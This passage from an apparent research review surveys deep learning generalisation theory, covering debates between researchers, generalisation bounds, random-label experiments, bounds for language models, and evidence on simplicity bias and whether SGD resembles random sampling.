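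One commenter defended the field differently, arguing that its failure to explain large language models is informative, because if a sophisticated theory of learning can't account for them, the explanation probably lies in the structure of the data. Chan replied that theory was sophisticated in 2016 and failed then too. Experiments in which networks memorised random labels had already shown that any explanation must consider what the network is asked to learn. The data can't be the whole explanation either, because no amount of data would make a rock generalise. Simon and colleagues expect to need theories of both data and learning.

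Chan had a longer argument with the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob in the comments on another post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), about those random-label experiments. Vaintrob asked readers to imagine people before the Second World War who feared that the sun would destroy the earth. They had rough idealisations, an exact solution for the hydrogen atom, a few limiting cases that were each wrong about the sun in some way, and crude instruments. Physicists improved these tools until they understood the sun, though a critic could have said at the start that none of this explained it even approximately. Vaintrob thought that theories explain only tiny fractions of what people observe until enough of the pieces are in place.

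Chan answered that physicists knew a great deal about the sun by then. By 1925 Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin had worked out what stars' atmospheres are made of. Physicists knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7 per cent more than one helium nucleus, and Arthur Eddington had argued that this lost mass powers the sun. They also knew how stars' brightness varies with mass, and what a dead star might become. Deep learning theory has scaling laws, which resemble the relation between brightness and mass, and perhaps its infinite limits are a poor equivalent of the dead stars. In Chan's view it has almost nothing that corresponds to the sun's composition or source of energy, because no one can explain how SGD produces capable systems.

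Chan preferred a comparison with Lord Kelvin, who used nineteenth-century physics to calculate that the sun was about 20 million years old. Fossils suggested that it was far older. More work with the same physics would not have corrected the answer, because Kelvin did not know about radioactivity or the equivalence of mass and energy. Chan wanted more investment in theory, but thought that learning mechanics had "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting". In Chan's view, a theory meant to explain much of deep learning should offer either a new insight comparable to relativity or striking experimental results. Chan credited singular learning theory, which studies how degenerate the loss is around a solution, with such insights.

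Vaintrob accepted the corrections about the history of physics and proposed mean-field theory as a better candidate than the neural tangent kernel. Mean-field theory describes how the whole population of hidden units in a wide network changes during training, and it allows the network to learn features. According to Vaintrob, the kernel theory can match how networks generalise on handwritten digits, but it does not find the algorithm they learn for modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock). Mean-field theory does. Adding corrections to the kernel theory doesn't help much, because the theory starts from a limit in which nothing interesting happens. Some of Vaintrob's evidence was unpublished. After talking to Vaintrob and reading more of the papers that Simon and colleagues cite, Chan became slightly more positive about deep learning theory, or at least about the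 mean-field work.

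## Have rigorous bounds predicted how networks generalise?

Learning mechanics gives up the worst-case guarantees that theorists spent decades proving. From the mid-1980s, the main mathematical approach to machine learning was to prove generalisation bounds, theorems that limit how far a model's error on new data can exceed its training error. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes researchers in early 2016 as cautiously optimistic that they would find the sense in which trained networks are simple and derive useful bounds from it.

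A bound is useful as a prediction only if it is tight enough to rule out some possible error rates, and it should rise and fall with the real error.

### A cap that depends on file size

The margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ for $n$ held-out examples doesn't apply to the training error, because the learned function depends on the training examples. Wilson gives a short proof of a version that does.

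1. Before seeing the data, give every function $h$ that the network could compute a prior probability $P(h)$.
2. Give each function its own margin, wide enough that the function has at most a $\delta P(h)$ chance of exceeding it. The old formula, with $\delta P(h)$ in place of $\delta$, gives the width.
3. Add up these chances. Since the priors add up to at most 1, the chance that any function at all exceeds its margin is at most $\delta$. The margin therefore holds for whichever function training picks.

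If a function that takes $K$ bits to write down has a prior of $2^{-K}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(w)-L_S(w)\le\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The length of any file from which a computer can rebuild the network is an upper limit on $K$, apart from a small correction for marking where the file ends, so there is no need to find the shortest description. The table shows the cap for 50,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$.

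| Size of the stored network | Cap on the gap |
|---|---|
| 16,000,000 bits (500,000 parameters of 32 bits) | 10.5 |
| 144,000 bits | 1.0 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 350 bits | 0.05 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 10.5 is vacuous. The bound drops below 1 only when the file has fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example, and ordinary networks have far more parameters than that. The bound is therefore useful only if the network is heavily compressed.

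### Networks that fit random labels

Older bounds depend on the whole set of functions that the network could compute, not on which one training picks. One measure of that set is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the network could label in every possible way. Another is its Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the network can fit random labels. If the VC bounds were roughly tight, even a network with 100,000 parameters would have been useless on new data.

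Theorists hoped that standard training would restrict networks to a much smaller set of functions. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which the networks memorised. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, fitting the random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as fitting the true ones. Networks also fitted pictures with scrambled pixels and pictures of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned the random labels of 95.2 per cent of its training pictures.

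Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels for $n$ examples, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10 this comes to 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth as many as in the Inception network they trained.

The experiment shows that bounds that depend only on the network's design and training procedure can't predict how well it generalises. Neither changed when the labels did, so any such bound must be the same for random and true labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least 90 points. With the true labels, the gap is about 11 points.

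This rules out useful bounds from VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. It also limits where a bound that two members of the team, Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, had helped to prove the year before can apply. They had shown that a short enough run of SGD is stable, meaning that removing one training example barely changes the trained network's loss on any input. A stable method can't memorise its training examples, because its output can't depend much on any one of them. Their guarantee didn't depend on the data, so it can't cover training runs like those in the experiment, where the networks did memorise their examples.

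### Bounds that grew with the data

This argument doesn't apply to a bound that depends on the trained network, because random labels lead to different parameters from true ones. Theorists proved several such bounds in 2017 and 2018. These bounds typically grow with how far the weights have moved from their starting values and how much each layer can stretch its input. They shrink with the square root of the number of examples and with the margin, which is how far the right label's score exceeds the next best.

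In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked how these bounds change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With $m$ training examples, the error on new digits fell as $m^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew as $m^{0.68}$. At those rates, increasing the training set from 128 to 32,768 examples cuts the error by a factor of about 11 and raises the bounds by a factor of about 43.

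The bounds grew because the weights grew fast enough with $m$ to outweigh the division by $\sqrt m$. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$, and the combined stretching of the layers grew in proportion to $m$. The bounds behaved better when each training step used more examples, so whether they grew or shrank depended on batch size, which engineers choose mainly for convenience and speed.

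These bounds implied that more data would hurt, which is a more serious problem than a looser constant would have been. A bound that is too large by a factor of a thousand can still show that more data will help.

### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, a technique that nearly all these bounds share. It guarantees that, for nearly every sample of data, the measured error is close to the true error for all the functions in some set at once. Theorists can tighten the guarantee by making the set smaller. Nagarajan and Kolter made it as small as possible, keeping only functions that training produces, and found cases where the guarantee still fails.

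The simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a short part that reveals the label and a long part that is random noise. After training, the informative part adds 4 to the score of the correct label on any input. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 more, because training has copied that example's noise into the weights. On a new example, the noise adds almost nothing, because two long random lists of numbers are nearly uncorrelated. The classifier therefore gets nearly all new examples right.

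If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the score of the correct label becomes $4-32=-28$, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed examples are exactly as probable a sample as the originals. A classifier with almost no true error can therefore have an error of 100 per cent on an ordinary sample. Any guarantee that covers all the classifiers and nearly all the samples must allow for a gap of almost 100 percentage points between the two errors. Excluding a few unlucky samples doesn't remove this gap, because theorists must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad sample.

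Nagarajan and Kolter then showed the same effect in a network. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which sphere a point came from. The error on new points fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$ when they increased the training set size $m$ from about 4,000 to 65,000. To build the bad sample, they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000 of them.

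Pictures of the boundary between the two classes showed that near a training point it bulged outwards or inwards far enough to take in both spheres, so the moved point kept its old label. Near a new random point, the boundary usually ran correctly between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn something simple overall, with small irregularities around their training examples that rarely affect new ones. These irregularities still add to the complexity measured in uniform convergence bounds.

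Their result doesn't cover training with an explicit penalty on large weights. It also concerns bounds that limit the gap in both directions, so in principle it might not apply to a bound that only limits how far the true error can exceed the measured error. However, they showed that current PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in these examples. These bounds generalise the description-length bound by comparing a prior over networks with a distribution over trained ones.

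### Measures that change when the error doesn't

Even a vacuous bound might contain a useful measure. For example, if networks with a smaller path norm reliably generalise better, engineers could use it to compare networks without relying on the bound's numerical value. Jiang and colleagues, and later Dziugaite and colleagues, tested this idea in large studies published in 2020. They changed one training setting after another and checked whether each measure moved in the same direction as the generalisation gap, but no measure did so under every change.

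In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis (2025) set a harder test than whether a measure moves in the right direction. They made small changes to training that hardly affected a network's error on new data and checked whether the measures changed. One of the measures was the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. Many theorists consider it the best measure of its kind.

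Zhang and Louis trained a network on pictures of clothes with SGD, and its path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. When they switched to Adam with the same learning rate, the norm was about 0.1 and both rose and fell. With a learning rate a tenth as large, the norm started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. The error on new pictures was similar in all three cases.

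One problem is that in some networks, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves every output unchanged. Zhang and Louis proved that two training schedules can take such a network through exactly the same sequence of functions with weights of very different sizes. A measure based on the size of the weights will then differ greatly between the two runs, even though the networks give the same outputs.

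Another measure, based on PAC-Bayes and the distance of the weights from zero, was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothes and the much harder pictures of CIFAR-10. It therefore didn't reflect the difficulty of the data, which is one of the main things that determine how well a network generalises.

### Why no bound is tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) studied formulas that estimate a model's true error from its training data and the function it learned. They proved that when a model can fit far more patterns than its data determine, no such formula is accurate for all training methods and all sources of data. This limits how far better proofs could improve these measures.

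The lamp box from the first section shows why. Suppose the training data are the four recorded rows and the learned rule is "copy A". There are two ways this could have happened:

- The lamp really does copy A, and the engineers used a method that favours that rule. The true error is zero.
- The lamp follows one of the sixteen rules that fit the record, chosen at random, and the method also picked a fitting rule at random. On average "copy A" is wrong for two of the eight switch settings, so the expected error is 25 per cent.

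The formula has the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The best compromise is 12.5 per cent, which is 12.5 points from the expected error in each case. Gastpar and colleagues' theorem gives the same figure for large problems. If the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension, every formula is wrong by about an eighth or more for a large share of the combinations of method and data.

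Knowing the training method helps, but Gastpar and colleagues proved that if a method learns some problems well, no formula can estimate its error accurately on every problem. In one of their examples, there are 11 possible labels and the methods favour a certain subset of functions. Such a method either learns the true function exactly or gets about 91 per cent of answers wrong. An estimate based on the method and its training data will be off by about 45 percentage points at least 40 per cent of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin to choose between the two outcomes.

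A bound can still be tight for a particular network and data set. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that theorists should state which data sources or training methods they expect their bound to be tight for. They add that other researchers may reasonably doubt whether the theorems apply to existing bounds, or whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere.

### Assumptions about the real world

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had made a related complaint in 2021, in the comments on Abram Demski's post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*. His main objection to theories of neural network generalisation was that they didn't seem aimed at explaining why networks learn programs that generalise, even though they can also memorise random labels. Since the same network can do both, the explanation has to include some assumption about real data, and Shah thought theorists were reluctant to make one.

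Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, replied that one line of research, infra-Bayesianism, was about exactly this. It is a theory of learning that allows partial models, which predict only some features of the world. It assumes only that some partial model is accurate enough to be useful, whereas the universal prior assumes that some program describes the whole world.

Shah asked whether this was an assumption at all, since perhaps every world has a partial model. Demski gave two counterexamples. The first was a world that computes what the learner expects and then does the opposite. The second, more realistic one was a world where nobody could predict anything without tracking every particle. In our world, simple small-scale rules often produce simple large-scale patterns, so we can predict a good deal without that much detail.

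This convinced Shah that the assumption was real and reasonable. But Shah thought the existing work was making little progress towards explaining neural networks, and Demski hadn't claimed otherwise. Demski cared more about whether learning theory could provide guarantees for an argument that an AI system is safe.

Shah's complaint mostly stands after this exchange. The existence of useful patterns in the world explains why some learner can succeed, but a learner that memorises its training data would fail in the same world. To explain why networks generalise, a theory must also link the patterns in the data to the functions that training finds.

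### Wilson's defence of older theory

Wilson thinks PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds have provided this link for decades, and that textbooks overlooked it. On this view, the random-label experiment refuted only the theories that penalise a network for what it could have learned, rather than for what it did learn, as the description-length bound does. Wilson applies this argument to three findings that people often call mysterious.

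The first is the success of overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than training examples. The bound uses the size of the compressed file, not the number of parameters, and large trained networks often compress to smaller files than small ones.

Benign overfitting is the ability to fit pure noise perfectly and still generalise when the data have a pattern. Wilson's polynomial with penalised higher-order terms can do this, even at order 150. So can a Gaussian process, an older statistical method. Wilson used one to reproduce the results of fitting CIFAR-10 with various shares of wrong labels. It fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and its accuracy on new pictures declined gradually as the share of wrong labels rose.

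The description-length bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. A random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits to record, so a network that reproduces 50,000 of them needs about 166,000 bits, even with the best compression. The cap is then 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing about new pictures. A network that has learned a real pattern can compress to a much smaller file, which gives a much lower cap.

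The third finding is double descent, in which the error on new data peaks and then falls again as a network grows. At the peak, the network has just enough parameters to fit the training data, so very few parameter settings can fit the data, including its noise. With more parameters, many settings fit equally well, and training can end at one that depends less on the noise.

Wilson measures this with the effective dimensionality, which adds up

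$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

over the directions in parameter space, where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $i$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. A sharply curved direction counts as nearly 1 and a flat one as nearly 0, so the sum is roughly the number of parameters that the data pin down. As Wilson widened a network trained on a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, this number rose and then fell again, and in the second descent the error fell with it. A linear model showed the same pattern, and physicists had described double descent in simple models as early as 1989.

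The best-known numerical result is from Lotfi and colleagues, who showed in 2022, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. To get this bound from the simple formula above, a network with no training errors would have to compress to about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. Their bounds also tracked double descent, because larger networks in the second descent fitted the data about equally well and compressed better.

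As Wilson argues, theorists were wrong to treat the random-label experiment as a problem for all existing theory. It is less clear that the older theory predicted any of these findings. The formula doesn't imply that larger networks will compress better. Researchers discovered this by training and measuring networks, and Wilson calls the reason an open question.

### Bounds for language models

Theorists have since extended these bounds to language models, where "non-vacuous" can mean very little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bounds on the number of internal features a model uses instead of its number of parameters. The table gives loss in bits per token (a word or part of one), where lower is better. The calibration size is the amount of data used to calculate the bound.

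| Model | Calibration size | Random guessing | Bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 15.62 | 20.11 | 7.37 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 15.62 | 14.84 | 7.37 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 17.97 | 15.42 | 6.44 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 17.97 | 13.60 | 6.43 |

A loss of 7.37 bits is like guessing among about 165 equally likely tokens. The better bound for GPT-2 Small guarantees only that the model does no worse than guessing among 29,000. This is non-vacuous because the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Gemma-2B is larger but has tighter bounds, which fits Wilson's claim that size need not loosen a bound.

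Much tighter bounds are possible for models that have already had most of their training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of language models after a common last stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. The bounds guarantee a minimum accuracy on new problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. These minimums were 9 to 51 per cent above the model's accuracy before this stage and within 6 to 11 per cent of its measured accuracy afterwards.

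They achieved this by counting only the bits that describe the change to the model. The original model's billions of parameters were not counted because they were fixed before this stage began. To make the change small, Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" in the normal way. They then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers off. The student's changes were on average 14,796 times as compressible as the teacher's, and the student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's performance.

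For example, if the change takes 100 bits to describe and there are 10,000 training problems, the margin is about 6 percentage points, provided the model answers each problem many times. The guarantee also requires that the original model didn't depend on those problems, which can be hard to check for a model trained on a large part of the web.

The prior matters even when training adjusts only a prompt. Suppose someone uses 500 examples to choose a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If every prompt is equally probable beforehand, specifying one takes about 1,560 bits and the cap is 1.04, which is vacuous. If a prior that favours ordinary sentences reduces this to 300 bits, the cap is 0.46. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise argues that uninformative priors can make such bounds vacuous when data are scarce, and uses more informative priors.

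### Whether a tight bound explains anything

A network that compresses to a small file and has a low training error is guaranteed to have a low error on new data. This explains why a given network generalises, but not why training produced a network with these properties, which people need to know before they train the next one.

The best bounds are even weaker evidence about ordinary training, because researchers deliberately made the networks compressible. Zhu and colleagues' student network shows that a good solution with a short description exists and can be found with deliberate effort. The teacher network, which was trained normally, might have learned something much more complicated. These bounds give only limited support to Hubinger's use of the universal prior, because they show that some accurate networks have short descriptions but not whether SGD tends to find such networks in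 ordinary training.

Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, that the extent to which large networks can be compressed is itself informative, and that some recent bounds for language models don't require compression at all. The first point is weaker than it looks, because two models can be equally accurate when only one has a proven bound. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the weights that store noise leaves a classifier that works just as well and has a good bound, but they proved that no uniform convergence argument can extend this bound to the original classifier.

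Lotfi and colleagues argued that their bounds were tight enough to explain generalisation. Zhang and Louis tested this claim and concluded that the tightest existing bound fails their audit in both its measure of fit and its measure of complexity. A bound that is close to the true error in one setting may not change in the right way in another.

People can also measure a finished network's performance by testing it on held-out examples, without compression or any theory about networks. Gastpar and colleagues accept this but say that a held-out test gives little insight into why a method works, whereas a good bound could predict how the method will behave in new conditions. So far, bounds have rarely made such predictions. When Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to problems from a different source, they needed problems from that source with known answers. The description-length term then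 disappeared from the formula, leaving essentially a held-out test.

The bound that has come closest to a successful forecast can be calculated without training the network. It depends on the probability that random parameters would make the network fit the training data, and it is lower when that probability is higher. Zhang and Louis found that the bound was close to the measured error, ranked the digit, clothing and CIFAR-10 datasets correctly by difficulty, and tracked how quickly error fell with more data. It also rose steadily as they replaced more of the labels with wrong ones.

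This bound uses the prior for very wide networks that Belrose recommended to Hubinger, so it too misses the effects of feature learning, and it can't reflect the choice of optimiser. It still did better than measures calculated from the trained weights, which suggests that much of what makes networks generalise is present before training starts.

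## Where does the bias towards simple functions come from?

The bound that did best in Zhang and Louis's tests, which Valle-Pérez and Louis had published in 2020, depends on how a network behaves with random parameters, before any training. This bears on the dispute between Hubinger and Belrose. Belrose had objected to the universal prior, arguing that SGD can't select for shorter programs. But a description-length model could still be roughly right if simple functions take up more of parameter space and SGD tends to end up in the larger regions. Researchers have tested both conditions.

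### Random networks compute simple functions

The parameter-function map can favour some functions even in a tiny network. Suppose a single artificial neuron controls the lamp from the first section. It gives each switch a weight of −1, 0 or 1, adds up the weights of the switches that are on, and lights the lamp if the total exceeds a threshold of either 0.5 or 1.5. There are $3^3\times 2=54$ settings of the weights and threshold. The lamp never lights in 28 of them, and the other 26 each give a different rule. A random setting therefore gives the simplest rule, "never light", 52 per cent of the time, although the neuron can compute 27 rules. The bias is crude, since the simple rule "copy A" has only one setting, the same number as the more complex "A and B but not C".

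In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven on-off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one on-off output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up many times, whereas the same one would almost never appear twice if all were equally probable. The pattern of frequencies suggests that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

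Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how complex a function is by counting the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string of its 128 outputs. The most frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, also correlated with frequency. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution made little difference.

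They had expected this from a general result about maps with short descriptions:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random parameters give the function $f$, $\tilde K(f)$ is a computable stand-in for its Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the function. We can describe a function by describing the map and then giving the function's place in a list of functions ordered from most to least probable. A function with a probability of 1/1,000 must be among the first 1,000, so its place takes at most about 10 bits to specify. High-probability functions therefore have short descriptions.

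The bound implies that complex functions are rare, but not that every simple function is common. It also holds for a map with no bias at all. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the result explains why any bias networks have should favour simplicity, but not why they are biased.

### Unused units

One reason for the bias is that a large network can compute a simple function with only a few of its units. Suppose a network with 10 units per layer is enough. We can build it into a network with 1,000 units per layer by using 10 of them and setting their incoming weights from the other 990 to zero. Each of the 10 has 1,000 incoming weights, so we fix 10,000 weights in a typical layer, and the other 990,000 can take any value. A function that needs 500 units per layer would require fixing 500,000. The free weights play the same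 role as the leftover bits after a short program in Hubinger's argument.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turned this into a theorem about networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Weights are real numbers, and fixing one exactly would leave a region with no volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that each fixed weight can move a little without spoiling the function. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ computes the true function. Now pick a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ at random from all those that fit $n$ training examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most about

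$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}.$$

The larger network has about $W^2D$ weights, but the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to $WD$. With the widths above, and depths of 3 for the small network and 10 for the large one, $wdWD$ is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights.

The theorem also covers training data with some wrong labels, where the network must fit the wrong labels too. But if a share $\epsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the error bound is roughly $W\epsilon$. For a network 1,000 units wide, this bound is vacuous unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

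The bias also depends on the type of unit. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that ReLU units are critical to the bias in typical networks, and changes the bias by learning new kinds of unit for particular data sets. Its examples come from four areas, including regression and tabular data, where a preference for simplicity might do harm.

### How strong the bias has to be

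A random network can be more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one and still usually compute something complex, because there are far more complex functions. About $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally probable. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total probability of complexity $K$ grows as $2^{0.2K}$. Together, the functions of complexity 120 are then about a million times as probable as those of complexity 20.

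In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to vary the strength of the bias. Earlier experiments could not do this, which made it hard to rule out other causes of good generalisation. Their networks used tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. When such a network starts with large random weights, small changes to its input can cause large changes in its output, and the bias towards simple functions gets weaker.

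They compared starting weights with a standard deviation of 1 and of 8, again on functions of seven on-off inputs. With the smaller weights, all levels of complexity were about equally probable. With the larger ones, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. Both fitted the training data, but when the true function was simple, the networks with larger starting weights generalised much worse. When it was very complex, both did badly. Larger starting weights also hurt generalisation on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. With ReLU units, the bias towards simple functions hardly depends on the size of the weights.

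Starting weights also affect how SGD moves, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the initial bias made the difference. Mingard and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions without modelling SGD. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$, so one that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 attempts. They multiplied this probability by the share of random networks at each level of complexity. The resulting predictions matched the main trends for both sizes of starting weight and for several true functions.

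### SGD compared with random sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) give the most direct evidence that SGD resembles random sampling. They trained the same network a million times, from different starting weights, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using the same 10,000 training pictures each time. They then recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 new pictures, and counted each of the $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible labellings as a different function.

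They used the prior for infinitely wide networks, which Belrose had recommended to Hubinger, to estimate the result of random sampling, because a network with randomly drawn parameters would practically never fit 10,000 pictures. The same few tens of functions took up 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and random sampling, and most of their probabilities agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Other kinds of network, data and optimiser gave broadly similar results.

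This agreement is less impressive than the $10^{30}$ suggests. Two methods that each get about 98 of 100 pictures right must both put most of their probability on labellings with few mistakes. If the same few pictures are hard for both, their most frequent functions will mostly be the same. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the same pictures are hard for SGD and random sampling than that the two methods have the same bias in general.

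Many researchers have instead credited the training procedure, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes. In the clearest case, a straight line has to separate two groups of points. Many lines can do this, but Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent approaches the one with the widest margin. A line chosen at random from those that separate the groups would usually have a narrower margin.

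For small problems, researchers can test random sampling directly by "guess and check", drawing random parameters until a network fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks found this way generalised about as well as those trained by SGD. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) attributed this result to poor starting weights. They used 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks by each method.

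| Method | Starting weights | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | standard, scaled to the layer's size | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight from between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce very confident outputs, so the loss was almost zero as soon as a network fitted the 16 pictures. The gradients then became tiny and SGD practically stopped. With standard starting weights, SGD kept going and found solutions with wider margins. Using smaller weights made no difference to guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these networks by a positive number doesn't change which answer gets the highest score.

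Peleg and Hein also found that widening the network helped SGD but hardly affected random sampling, while adding layers hurt both. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proved that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent. The proof concerns a model that recovers a matrix from incomplete measurements by writing it as a product of several other matrices, much like a deep linear network. As the width grows, guess and check gets worse until the training data don't help at all. Each entry of a very wide random product is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become nearly independent, so fitting some of them barely helps predict the others.

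Extra depth has the opposite effect. A normalised product of many random matrices tends to be close to a very simple matrix, and Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth. Their result on width is compatible with Madhow and Wang's error bound, which also gets worse as the network gets wider.

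### The amount of training data

Part of the conflict between these experiments may come from the size of their training sets. Guess and check is practical only with a few dozen examples, since a random guess at two-way labels fits 16 pictures about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 pictures about once in four billion. In 2026 Yang and colleagues studied larger training sets with a method from molecular physics. They found that in many cases the typical network with low training loss did at least as well as networks trained by SGD, but in one case this stopped being true once the network was wide enough.

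Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used training sets of intermediate size, with 30, 300 or 600 pictures of digits or clothes in ten classes. They used another method from physics, a random walk through parameter settings. Each combination of training and test accuracy has a penalty, which rises whenever the walk visits it. This pushes the walk towards rare combinations, such as those with perfect training accuracy, and the final penalties show how much of parameter space each combination takes up. SGD's advantage over random networks that fit the data generally shrank as the training set grew.

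Their networks had no more than about 152,000 weights, and each weight could only be 1 or −1, so the result may not carry over to ordinary networks. But it suggests how both sides could be right. With very little data, SGD finds better solutions than a random draw. With more data, most of the parameter settings that still fit also generalise, so it matters less how training chooses between them. Data alone can't explain this second result, because when Belrose and Pope counted each function equally, almost all the functions that fit even 992 correct sums were bad. Good functions must also take up more of the network's parameter space.

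### The chance of hitting a trained network

A year after the dispute with Hubinger, Belrose helped to develop a method for measuring this space in much larger networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network's parameters and move in a random direction until the outputs change noticeably. They repeat this in many directions and calculate a volume from the distances. In $N$ dimensions, volume grows as the $N$th power of distance, so a few directions in which the distance is unusually long account for nearly all of the volume. Random sampling tends to miss these directions, so Scherlis and Belrose use statistics that the Adam optimiser already collects to steer the search towards directions to which the network is less sensitive.

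For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, researchers estimated that randomly drawn starting weights would land in the trained model's region about once in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ attempts. This corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per parameter. An ordinary file that stores each parameter in 32 bits would be shorter, so the estimate is not close to the model's shortest description. The method also tends to underestimate the region's volume, and it covers only the region around one set of weights, although many other sets produce an equivalent network.

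The tiny probability is not evidence against the idea that SGD favours larger regions, because the regions of worse networks could be even smaller. Scherlis and Belrose tested this by comparing an image network with a poisoned version, which, like those of Huang and colleagues, was trained to fit its training data but fail on other pictures. The poisoned network had the larger region for much of training, apparently because the poisoning slowed its learning, but it had the smaller region by the end. The language model's region also shrank during training, as we would expect if the description gets longer as a network learns more.

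Scherlis and Belrose doubt that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, SGD samples each in proportion to its prior probability. They prefer a weaker hypothesis, that SGD reaches each low-loss region roughly in proportion to the region's size but is biased in which points it reaches within the region. They haven't tested this directly, which would require measuring how many starting points lead to each kind of trained network.

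### Singular learning theory

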